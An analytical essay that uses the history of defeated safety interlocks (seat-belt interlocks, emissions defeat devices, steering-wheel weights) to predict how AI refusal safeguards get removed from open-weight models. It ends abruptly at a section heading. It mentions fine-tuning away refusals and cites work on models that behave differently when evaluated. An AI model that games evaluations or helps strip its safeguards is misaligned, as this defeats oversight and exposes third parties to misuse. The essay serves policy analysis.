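# What the circumvention of safety interlocks predicts about the removal of AI safeguards

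## Safeguards, defeat devices and the comparison with AI

A safeguard is a feature built into a product to prevent a harmful use or outcome. Cars, factory machines, diesel engines and DVDs have all had safeguards, and in each case some of the people who made, sold or used the product disabled them. AI developers now build safeguards into their models, mainly by training them to decline harmful requests, and some users remove those too. The older cases go back half a century, so we can see which safeguards lasted. They can support predictions about AI if it resembles them in the factors that decide the outcome, such as how much money or effort a bypass takes and whom it harms.

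### Interlocks

An interlock is a safeguard that blocks a function until a safety condition is met. For example, a car will not start until the driver buckles up, or a press will not close while its gate is open. *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for factory machines, describes an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard is not closed. In a common design, a part on the gate called the actuator trips a switch on the frame when the gate shuts. The control system receives only the switch's signal, so anything else that trips the switch will also let the machine run.

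The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), defined "defeat" as an action that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary safety measures. It added a narrower term, defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", for what a worker can do by hand or with objects lying around, such as coins, keys, adhesive tape, string, wire or a spare actuator. Designers have to make interlocks that withstand this narrower kind of defeat, but not ones that withstand an engineer with a couple of days to work on them. The 2024 draft also grades coded actuators, which a coin cannot imitate, by the number of codes they come in, from fewer than ten (low) to more than 1,000 (high).

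### Defeat devices and the people who fit them

A defeat device is hardware or software, fitted by the maker or added later, that makes a safeguard stop working or report falsely. The term comes from vehicle-emissions law, where it has a narrower meaning. For heavy-duty engines, the federal definition in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* covers an auxiliary control in the maker's own design that makes the emissions system less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The rule exempts a control if the official test already substantially includes those conditions, if the vehicle needs it to avoid damage or an accident, if it does no more than help the engine start, or if it keeps certain emergency vehicles running. A shorter definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers a device that senses when the engine is running outside normal test conditions and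 then reduces emission control. Volkswagen's diesel software, which the US authorities exposed in 2015, is the best-known example.

Other rules deal with what happens after a vehicle leaves the factory. In the text CounselStack reproduces, one clause forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable an emissions control on a vehicle already sold. The next forbids making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to bypass such a control. The US Environmental Protection Agency makes the same distinction in its enforcement, keeping its actions against cheating manufacturers separate from a national initiative against people who make, sell or install aftermarket defeat devices (EPA, 2020).

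The law thus distinguishes three parties who defeat safeguards, and their incentives differ. A user disables the safeguard on one unit and benefits personally. A seller or workshop disables safeguards on other people's units for money, so one business can account for a great many disabled units, and one prosecution can stop it. A manufacturer can compromise the safeguard on every unit before delivering any, and its customers may never find out.

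### Weights, training and who holds the model

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage, pretraining, runs for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples and gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model.

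Refusal training comes after pretraining. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines such requests. This changes the model's behaviour far more than its knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove. A model that declines to explain something may therefore still have the knowledge to explain it, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can try to train the refusal away.

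Whether a user can do that depends mainly on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the host's powers as monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The host has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, people download more than 3 million times a month.

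Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, and researchers have used that route to weaken safeguards too. Most people who modify open weights do so for reasons unrelated to safeguards. They adapt models to minority languages or medical notes, or run them privately on their own machines, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness. But the same access also lets people remove safeguards. A machine builder can make an interlock's actuator hard to imitate without making the press useless, but a developer who blocks all fine-tuning takes away much of the reason for releasing the weights.

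A filter that screens requests and answers is a separate program, rather like the switch on the gate, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Trained refusal, by contrast, is in the model's weights, so removing it means altering them. An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose refusal behaviour someone has deliberately removed. Tamper resistance is how much modification a safeguard in the weights can withstand.

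### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have applied ideas from the older cases to AI, though usually to answer a different question. They have drawn most on the Volkswagen case. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) compared it with an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to cheat a test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, developed the parallel into a three-part definition. A model contains a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes an evaluation from ordinary use, if that feature triggers an undeclared change in its behaviour, and if the change makes it do better on the evaluation's stated criterion. One of his examples closely resembles the Volkswagen case. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, where it briefly came second, but released a different version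 to the public.

This comparison is with a maker that cheats. An openly declared refusal falls outside the definition, as Ferrara points out, and so does a user openly stripping refusals from a downloaded model. Ferrara also classed nineteen of the thirty cases he collected as arising from training without anyone having engineered them, and emissions law has no counterpart to such cases.

Copy protection is a closer comparison when users are the ones removing the safeguards. In the essay *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Muffett, a security engineer, likened attempts to keep model weights secret to the failed attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and the copying of music and films, and argued that protecting weights will matter less with time. He was writing about theft, which is irrelevant when the developer publishes the weights. All three of his precedents are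 failures, so they cannot explain why some controls fail and others hold. *Structured access* (2022) made the more general point that users with a local copy can edit the code to remove safety features, and called control over software on the user's own computer an "uphill struggle". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) nonetheless suggests borrowing a method from copy protection, encrypting a model's parameters so that only holders of a key can modify it, but concedes that such techniques are at an early stage.

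Interlocks have appeared in the AI literature mainly as a way to restrain the machine. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) designs three for an AI agent: a stop button, a time limit, and a cut-out that trips when a measure of the agent's power passes a threshold. There the person at the controls wants the interlock to work, whereas in the seat-belt and factory cases that person disables it.

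### When a bypass pays

Whether a user bypasses a safeguard depends on five quantities. Let B be the benefit of the bypass to the user, C its cost in money and effort, p the chance of being caught, F the penalty, and L the value to the user of the protection or function lost. Leaving the safeguard alone changes nothing. Bypassing it brings B, costs C, forfeits L and carries an expected penalty of p times F. The user comes out ahead, and so bypasses, when

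B > C + pF + L

In a hypothetical factory, with invented numbers, operators lose time to an interlocked gate. The time each would save by defeating the interlock is worth between $0 and $1,000 a year, spread evenly across operators. Defeating it takes an electrician and costs $500. The chance of being caught is 5% and the fine is $2,000, so the expected penalty is $100. Each operator values the gate's protection at $200, so only the one in five who would gain more than $800 defeat the interlock. Then someone designs a plastic part that does the same job for $10.

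| Invented situation | C | pF | L | Benefit needed | Share who bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician needed | $500 | $100 | $200 | $800 | 20% |
| $10 part on sale | $10 | $100 | $200 | $310 | 69% |
| $10 part, and the gate protects only other people | $10 | $100 | $0 | $110 | 89% |

The last column is the bypass rate, the share of units or users for which the safeguard has been disabled. To bring it back from 69% to 20% by punishment alone, the factory would have to raise the fine to $11,800 or catch almost 30% of offenders. It could also add a slow mode that let operators do part of the work with the gate open. If this cut everyone's benefit from a bypass by $400, the rate would fall to 29% without any change to the fine. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to its interlock standard that alternative modes of operation can remove the temptation to defeat the device.

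The rule uses the user's own estimates of B and L, so a driver who doesn't expect to crash will underestimate L. It leaves out harm to others, except where a regulator includes it in the penalty. It also describes only the user's choice, whereas a workshop weighs its fees against its own risk of prosecution.

### Three ways a safeguard ends

Durability is how long, and for what share of units, a safeguard keeps working after release. It can run out in three ways.

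Users may defeat the safeguard one machine at a time. A coin wedged into the switch on one press does not disable the safeguard on the next, so the cost C applies again to each machine. In that case the bypass rate climbs gradually, and inspection or a better design can still limit it.

Alternatively, a safeguard may be open to a copyable defeat, a way round it that one person works out and others can use with almost no effort. *ECAKP* (2011) describes a student who noticed that holding down the shift key while a music CD loaded kept the copy-protection software from starting. Once the trick was online, listeners needed no skill to use it. A person who downloads an uncensored model does not even have to perform a trick. On a hosted model, a shared trick works only until the developer blocks it.

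The last way is repeal. Congress ended the American requirement for seat-belt interlocks in 1974, after one model year, although most of the devices could have kept working. An AI developer can likewise drop a safeguard from its next release if customers dislike it.

A safeguard can also achieve little even when no one bypasses it, because users switch to an unprotected substitute. This is called displacement, and it does not raise the bypass rate.

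### The cases side by side

| Safeguard | Who bears the harm of a bypass | Who gains from it | Is the defeat copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Mostly the driver and passengers | The driver | The know-how is; each car still needs the work |
| Driver monitoring | Driver, passengers, other road users | The driver; sellers of the weights | Cheap to manufacture, one per car |
| Diesel emissions controls | People who breathe the exhaust | Owners, workshops, sellers of parts | The software is; the hardware work is not |
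| Machine guards | The operator and co-workers | Operator and employer | Mostly not |
| Copy protection | Rights holders | People who copy or distribute | Yes |
| Refusal training, open weights | Mostly victims of misuse | Users who want the refused output | Yes, as a finished download |
| Refusal training, hosted model | Mostly victims of misuse | Users who want the refused output | Partly, until the developer blocks it |

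Refusal training on open weights combines two weaknesses. As with diesel exhaust, most of the harm falls on other people, so L does little to deter the user. As with copy protection, the defeat spreads with almost no effort, so C is close to zero for everyone after the first person. If nobody is looking, pF is also close to zero, and the decision depends on B. For most people B is probably small, since they seldom ask for anything a model would refuse, and Bengio and colleagues expect many users to have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The bypass rate could therefore stay low even though the safeguard fails against the few people it is meant to stop.

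## Interlocks that stop the engine from starting

Front seat belts became standard equipment in American cars in 1964, but for years most people did not wear them. Advertising campaigns hardly changed that, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). In cars built from 1968 to 1971, 9 to 16% of drivers wore only a lap belt, and 1 to 6% wore both a lap and a shoulder belt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, wanted protection that needed no action from the occupant, chiefly airbags. When technical and political obstacles delayed these systems, the agency looked for ways to make people buckle up.

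### The buzzer

From January 1972, NHTSA let manufacturers fit a seat belt reminder instead of automatic protection, and nearly all of them did. If the driver put the car in gear with a front belt still stowed, a light flashed and a buzzer sounded for at least a minute.

The sensor detected only whether the belt was buckled or out of its reel, not whether anyone was wearing it. Drivers therefore silenced the buzzer permanently by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting the webbing so that it could not rewind.

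Early studies disagreed about how much the buzzer increased belt use. *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) collected several of them. Ford had observed 54% belt use in new cars with the buzzer and 29% in new cars without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found 18% with the buzzer and 16% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ford also found that belt use was about 17% lower among people who had owned their cars for three months than among those who had owned them for one month.

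### Sit, buckle, start

NHTSA required the interlock to defeat the tricks of knotting the belt and tucking it in. From 15 August 1973, in time for the 1974 models, every new car without automatic protection had to have one. A switch in the seat detected an occupant, a second sensor detected the belt, and a logic circuit checked the order. The engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or buckled the belt, so a belt fastened beforehand did not count. The same rule applied to a front passenger, and a buzzer sounded if anyone unbuckled during the trip. The shoulder strap could also no longer be detached from the lap belt.

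The design still could not force anyone to wear the belt. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported at the time that Chrysler's chief safety engineer, Roy Haeusler, called it a reminder and not a "compeller". A driver could sit on the buckled belt, though he would have to refasten it each time he left the seat.

NHTSA tested the system briefly before requiring it. Between September 1972 and January 1973, Cohen and Brown fitted rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with counters that recorded engine starts and pulls on the belt, and interviewed customers when they returned the cars. They tested four arrangements one after another. Customers used a belt on 23% of trips with no warning system, 51% with the 1972 buzzer, 49% with a buzzer and the new logic, and 56% with the full interlock. The last three figures did not differ significantly. The trial therefore detected no added benefit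 from the starter cut-out, by far the most intrusive part of the design, but only 94 customers drove with it and a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The one-piece belt seems to have mattered more. In the two groups that had it, 65% and 80% said they wore the shoulder strap on most trips, compared with less than 10% in the other two.

In the interviews, nearly a third of the customers in every group said they would disconnect the system if they had it in their own car, and another 19% of the interlock group said they would modify it. Someone who rents a car for two days has little reason to interfere with its wiring, so the trial could not show how owners would behave over a year. The same limitation applies to an earlier federal test, in which government employees driving government cars with interlocks buckled up 95% of the time.

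### How many drivers bypassed it

Once the 1974 models were on the road, Robertson, of the Insurance Institute, arranged roadside counts of belt use at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas. In results from 1975 that the Transportation Research Board summarises, 59% of drivers of 1974 models wore a belt, 48% with the shoulder strap and 11% without. In 1973 models, which had only the buzzer, 28% of drivers wore one. In 1972 models, 25% did in cars with a buzzer and 23% in cars without.

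An often quoted figure is that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had bypassed the interlock. It almost certainly comes from subtracting the 59% belt use that Robertson reported from 100%. His observers checked belts, not wiring. An unbelted driver might have disconnected the interlock, but he might also have unbuckled after starting and put up with the buzzer, or driven a car whose interlock had failed. The figure also misses any drivers who had disconnected the interlock but wore the belt anyway.

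In a larger study for NHTSA, *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) sent observers to street corners in 19 cities and had state motor-vehicle departments confirm each car's model year from its number plate. From February to October 1974, 67% of drivers of 1974 models wore some kind of belt, compared with about 28% or slightly less of people in 1973 models. The researchers then telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 models. Of these, 33% said that someone had disabled the interlock, mostly by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% said they left it working but fooled it, for instance by buckling the belt behind their backs or hooking it on the door handle. In total, 46% bypassed the interlock at least some of the time, while 35% said they usually wore no belt. The quoted 41% is therefore close to the bypass rate, but only by coincidence.

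The 33% is also close to what the rental customers had predicted they would do. NHTSA therefore had a good forecast four months before its rule took effect, although stated intentions are often a poor guide to behaviour.

The interviews show why so many drivers found a bypass worthwhile. In the earlier inequality, the cost C was little more than the trouble of finding a plug, and the expected penalty pF had little influence. Of all the drivers asked, 23% still had a working interlock and wanted to get rid of it. Their reasons for not having done so were mostly practical: 8% of all drivers had never got around to it, 5% found it too complicated and 4% feared damaging the ignition, while only 2% mentioned the law.

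The benefit B grew with use. Among people who drove less than 10,000 miles a year, 28% reported a defeated interlock, compared with 43% of those who drove 20,000 miles or more. Someone who starts the car ten times a day has to deal with the interlock ten times, and drivers who bypassed it often gave short trips as a reason, along with inconvenience and discomfort. The interlock was therefore defeated most often among the people most exposed to crashes.

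Faults added to the irritation. Of the drivers, 19% had experienced a malfunction, and 9% had been unable to start the car even after fastening the belt. Bags on the passenger seat could also trigger the system, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. A driver whose car won't start with his belt fastened has a reason to disconnect the interlock, whatever he thinks of seat belts.

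### How fast the effect faded

Belt use in 1974 models fell as the cars aged. Of people who had owned theirs for up to six months, 30% reported a defeated interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned theirs for 15 to 18 months. A follow-up study, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976), extended the street counts to June 1975. The table gives the share of drivers and front passengers wearing at least a lap belt, and the gap between the two model years, calculated from the monthly counts.

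| Month | 1974 models | 1973 models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 76% | 27% | 49 |
| June 1974 | 75% | 28% | 47 |
| August 1974 | 66% | 28% | 38 |
| October 1974 | 51% | 28% | 23 |
| February 1975 | 48% | 22% | 26 |
| June 1975 | 43% | 20% | 23 |

The gap in belt use between 1974 and 1973 models hardly moved until the summer of 1974, halved by October and then held at roughly 23 points, though people usually describe it as a steady decline. This pattern suggests that most owners who minded the interlock enough to disable it did so within about a year, and that the rest left it alone. Even in June 1975, people in 1974 models were twice as likely to wear a belt as people in 1973 models. We cannot attribute all of that difference to the interlock, because the 1974 cars also had a better belt.

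The 1975 model year gave a cleaner comparison because manufacturers changed the warning system partway through it. Some cars had the full interlock. For a short time, others came with the starter cut-out disconnected but with a light and buzzer that continued until the driver sat down and buckled up, in that order. Later cars had only a light and buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 owners and drivers in the same 19 cities.

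| System when the owner took delivery | Drivers who said they wore a belt | Drivers who said the system had been defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Continuous light and buzzer, sit-then-buckle logic | 70% | 20% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| No warning system | 24% | – |

The continuous buzzer did better than the interlock, probably because more owners left it connected. The buzzer was annoying, but it never stopped the driver from moving the car out of the garage. The comparison has weaknesses, since nobody assigned the systems at random and owners had to remember which one their car had come with. Owners of the interlock cars had also had them longer, an average of 10.7 months against 7.7 for cars with the short warning, which gave them more time to disable the system. Among drivers who were both observed and interviewed, the observed rates were closer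 together but in the same order: 65% with the continuous buzzer, 50% with the interlock, 44% with the short warning and 31% with nothing.

### Repeal

In August 1974, a year after the rule took effect and before these results were available, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to make the interlock optional. A conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat sponsored the Senate bill. Public Law 93-492, enacted that October, barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

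The case for the interlock was strong in theory. Westefeld and Phillips cite an estimate that seat belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths in 1972. Opponents replied that people who didn't wear seat belts endangered mainly themselves, and that the government had no business deciding whether a citizen's car would start. Many drivers wrote to their representatives with these objections.

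Even drivers who usually wore their belts often disliked the interlock. In the telephone survey, 59% of all drivers had an unfavourable impression of it and 36% a favourable one. Among those who usually wore both straps, 41% had an unfavourable impression. The interlock required them to buckle up in a prescribed order every time, even just to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway. These drivers gained little from a bypass, but they could still resent the device and support repealing the requirement.

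In the month of the House vote, observers found 66% of people in 1974 models wearing a belt and 28% in 1973 models, so the interlock was still more than doubling belt use when the House voted against it. Most of the decline in its effect came in the following weeks. The vote may have contributed, since drivers had less reason to respect a rule that Congress was about to scrap, but the counts can't show whether it did.

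The Transportation Research Board concluded that a device can be so intrusive that people disable it, buy something else or turn to politics, and that its real effectiveness may then fall to zero, whatever its potential. In 1974 nearly every new car model had an interlock, so new-car buyers who objected had little choice but to unplug it or appeal to Congress.

### After the interlock

NHTSA replaced the interlock with the weakest reminder in the table, a light and a sound lasting four to eight seconds. The board found no empirical justification for that duration. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental-car drivers with the short warning wore lap and shoulder belts as they left, compared with 12.8% of those with no warning.

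Three years after the repeal, drivers of the old interlock cars were still more likely to wear belts than drivers of newer cars. Automotive Fleet reported a 1977 NHTSA survey in which 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 models and 19.8% in the newest ones. Belt use is normally highest in the newest cars. The difference is real but small compared with the 76% belt use of February 1974. Robertson (1976), in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, called the gains in 1974–76 models extremely modest compared with what airbags and compulsory belt use could achieve together.

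In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection, but offered to drop the requirement if enough states passed laws making people wear belts. The car industry lobbied hard for such laws. New York passed the first that year, and 42 states had one by 1992. Observed belt use rose from 14% to 62% over the same period.

Belt laws let police fine unbelted drivers, and their effect depended on how likely and how large the fine was. In 2002, belt use averaged 80% where police could stop a car solely because the driver was unbelted, and 69% elsewhere. A comparison of states in 1998 and 1999 found belt use about six percentage points higher where the fine and court costs came to at least $30. The public had disliked the idea of belt laws, too. In a 1978 national poll, people preferred automatic protection by two to one over any policy that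 forced them to buckle up, whether by interlock or by law. But unlike an interlock, a belt law doesn't stop the car from starting, and drivers who wear their belts never notice it.

Automatic protection came in two forms, only one of which lasted. Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* distinguishes active devices, which the user must operate on each trip, from passive ones, which need no action and may go unnoticed. Manufacturers first tried passive belts. In the most popular design, a motor pulled the shoulder strap along a rail above the door and across the occupant. Most surveys found that more people wore these belts, but they were cumbersome and unreliable, and the rule required manufacturers to include an easy way to disconnect them. Many also had a separate lap belt that the occupant had to fasten by hand.

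Airbags displaced them within a few years, and Congress later made airbags compulsory. An airbag does nothing until a crash, so disabling one saves the driver no time. The benefit B of disabling it is therefore close to zero, and the safeguard needs little protection. Police and hard-to-find plugs had little to do with why airbags lasted.

### Belt interlocks today

Congress relaxed its position in a 2012 highway law that let manufacturers offer belt interlocks as an alternative way to meet certain safety standards. General Motors then sold one as an option on 2015 fleet vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet. It let the engine start but kept the gearshift in "park" until the driver and front passenger had buckled up.

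The Insurance Institute tested a gearshift interlock of this kind on 32 volunteers in Maryland who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a seat belt and admitted that they did not always wear one. It concluded that the device could raise belt use. The Day also reports that only 32% of people asked favoured the strongest version, an interlock on the ignition.

A milder device locked the gearshift for eight seconds if the driver had not buckled up. Behaviorist Book Club's *Increasing seat belt use in service vehicle drivers with a gearshift delay* describes a 2010 experiment by Van Houten and colleagues with 101 drivers of service vehicles, in which belt use rose by 40%. Drivers who refused to buckle up could wait out the delay, so they had little to gain from tampering. The vehicle also belonged to an employer, who could notice tampering.

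Ordinary private cars now use audible warnings again. By 2022 the front-seat warning in most new models lasted far longer than the law required, usually 90 seconds or more, and drivers tolerated it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) cites this as evidence that the existing four-second minimum was out of date. The new rule requires at least 30 seconds of sound when someone starts the car with a front-seat occupant unbuckled. Above 10 km/h the sound must continue until the occupant buckles up. The rule also adds a warning for rear seats. NHTSA expects it to save about 50 lives a year once every car complies.

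Manufacturers originally had until September 2026 to comply for front seats and until September 2027 for rear seats. After they asked for more time to redesign instrument panels and test software, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both dates to 1 September 2028. Until then, manufacturers can legally sell cars with the short sound.

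In 1974, Congress outlawed continuous warning sounds for seat belts along with the interlock. Few people will hear such a warning now, because 91.6% of front-seat occupants wore belts in 2022, and people who wear belts will rarely set it off. By contrast, when the interlock arrived in August 1973, most American drivers did not wear belts, and it burdened even those who did.

### Alcohol interlocks

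One kind of starter interlock, the alcohol interlock, has survived for decades. Courts and licensing authorities order convicted drink-drivers to have one fitted, often as a condition of driving again. The driver blows into a handset wired to the ignition, and the car will not start if the device measures more alcohol than a low limit. It stops the engine from starting just as the 1974 system did and is much more annoying, but it has never provoked a comparable backlash.

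In principle, a driver could easily get past the first test by having a sober friend blow into the handset, so the device requires further breath tests at unpredictable intervals during the trip. If the driver fails or ignores one, the device does not cut the engine in traffic, but it records this, and many models also sound the horn or flash the lights. The device logs every test result, every start and any loss of power that might indicate tampering. Many devices have a camera that photographs whoever is blowing. The driver must regularly bring the car in so that a technician can download the log and inspect the wiring, and the device locks the car if the driver misses an appointment. The provider reports violations to the authority, which can lengthen the order or withdraw the licence.

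All of this raises p, the chance of being caught. For the belt interlock p was practically nil, because in 1974 nobody checked whether the plug under a private citizen's seat was still connected. Alcohol interlocks also have few enough users for someone to look at each log. Those users are convicted drivers, whose complaints carry little weight with legislators, and other road users benefit directly from the restriction.

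*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. While drivers had an interlock installed, their re-arrest rate for drink-driving was lower than that of comparison groups by a median of 67%. After the device was removed, the rate returned to about the level of the comparison groups. An earlier Cochrane review by Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004) found the same pattern. Most of the studies were not randomised, and offenders who agree to an interlock may be more careful to begin with. But more careful drivers should still have had a lower re-arrest rate after removal, and they did not, which suggests that the device itself caused most of the reduction.

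It also means that the device changed what drivers could do without changing their habits. The evidence for the belt interlock is less clear, because some belt-wearing continued in old interlock cars, perhaps because the interlock still worked in many of them.

The easiest way to get around an alcohol interlock is to drive another car. The interlock's log does not record such trips, though a suspiciously low mileage may hint at them. Many offenders never have the device fitted, because they either give up driving while the requirement lasts or drive without a licence. Supervision keeps the interlock working on the car that has it, but does not stop offenders from driving a car without one.

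### A prediction for AI

The belt interlock suggests that a safeguard which obstructs ordinary users every day will lose political support while it still works. An AI developer will seldom need a legislature to weaken such a safeguard, because it can train the next release to refuse less. If the prediction is right, developers will first relax the refusals that interrupt ordinary work, even while those refusals still stop most of the people who encounter them. Refusals that few users encounter should last longer, as the airbag did. It would be evidence against the prediction if a developer kept broad, frequently triggered refusals through several releases despite complaints.

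AI developers will probably face pressure to remove safeguards sooner than car makers did in 1974, because customers who dislike a model's refusals can switch to another model, whereas nearly all car makers had to fit the same device. But the public may tolerate more inconvenience from AI safeguards, because a misused model mostly harms other people, while an unbelted driver mostly risks his own life. The American retreat on diesel controls in 2025 and 2026 shows that protecting other people doesn't guarantee this tolerance.

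The alcohol interlock shows that even an obstructive safeguard can last when someone can watch the individual user and act on what they see. An AI developer can do this for accounts on its own servers, and can apply its strictest controls to the few that worry it. It cannot watch a person running downloaded weights at home, who is in much the same position as the owner of a 1974 car who could reach the seat-belt interlock's plug and disconnect it.

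## Weights that fool driver monitoring

Many new cars can steer themselves along a motorway, hold a set speed and slow down for the vehicle in front. This is called partial, or Level 2, automation, and the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the car makes a mistake. According to *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026), 70% of new passenger cars sold in China since the start of 2026 have it.

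Drivers with little to do tend to stop watching the road. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that after a month with a Volvo's partial automation, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove unaided. Most cars with partial automation therefore have a safeguard that monitors the driver.

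### Measuring attention at the steering wheel

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) explains that a car can only infer attention from behaviour, such as whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. For years Tesla's Autopilot relied on a torque sensor, which registers turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers nothing for a while, the car shows a grey icon and a flashing blue light to prompt the driver to apply a slight force. If the driver still does nothing, the car sounds a series of tones, and finally slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

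Turning force is used to infer whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, and hands on the wheel are used to infer attention. Both inferences can be wrong. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road with a hand resting too lightly for the sensor to register. In Mueller and colleagues' Tesla study, about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. These false alarms give even careful drivers a reason to want the check removed.

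The sensor also cannot distinguish a hand from other sources of force. A weight fixed to one side of the rim pulls slightly on the wheel all the time, much as a resting hand does, so it passes the check with nobody holding the wheel. The 1972 seat belt buzzer had the same weakness, since it could not detect whether the driver was wearing the buckled belt.

### The Autopilot Buddy

In 2018 a company was selling such a weight, the Autopilot Buddy, for $199. Fleishman (2018), in *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs*, named the seller as Dolder, Falco and Reese Partners and described a clamp that attached to the wheel with magnets. The company called it a "nag reduction device". Tesla had recently made its hands-on-wheel reminders more insistent through software updates, which helped create a market for the device, and the company promised drivers the feel of the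 earlier version. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported that video bloggers promoted the device and that it became somewhat popular.

According to Car Throttle's *'Autopilot Cheat' Device Under Fire From NHTSA*, the seller said the product was not for hands-free driving and was "designed for closed track use only", though a driver on a closed track has little use for Autopilot. On 19 June 2018 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered the company to stop. Its *Consumer Advisory* (2018) gave the company ten days to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. NHTSA had authority over the seller because aftermarket devices count as motor vehicle equipment. The company soon stated on its website that it was not taking American orders.

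The order stopped one supplier, as penalties on sellers of diesel defeat devices do, but it did not recover the weights already on people's steering wheels. The product was not hard to copy, and Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) reports that knock-offs stayed on the market.

### Drivers who learn the timing

Drivers can also satisfy the torque check without buying anything. Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after about an hour and a half of training. Cameras recorded the driver, the display and the road. From ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it, annotators noted frame by frame where drivers were looking, where their hands were and what else they were doing.

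The volunteers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. They responded too slowly to only 72 warnings, which then escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

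Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how little they had to do when the warning light flashed. As the month went on, they also took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the time of a warning.

At that warning rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles on Autopilot has to respond about 3,200 times. A $199 weight would remove nearly all of those interruptions for about six cents each. In the earlier inequality, B grows with every mile, C is a single payment, and pF is close to zero because the car registers the weight as a hand. The main term against the purchase is L, the value of the warnings to the driver, and a driver who trusts the car will consider it small.

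The study was small, and 12 of its 14 drivers were men. It covered only behaviour around the warnings, not whole trips, so it doesn't show whether the drivers became more distracted overall. It is also no guide to the use of weights, since hardly anyone would fit one in a borrowed car full of recording cameras. Mueller and colleagues were hopeful because the steep fall in escalations shows that people change their behaviour to avoid a lockout, so a check that measured attention better might make them more attentive.

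A second IIHS study gave 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which split the drivers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with the automation on than off. The group that drove after Volvo updated its attention reminders was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. Unlike the other two, this group did not become more distracted over the month, but the researchers had recruited it differently, from people who drove a lot on highways. They could not say whether the new reminders had made any difference.

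### Cameras and the 2023 recall

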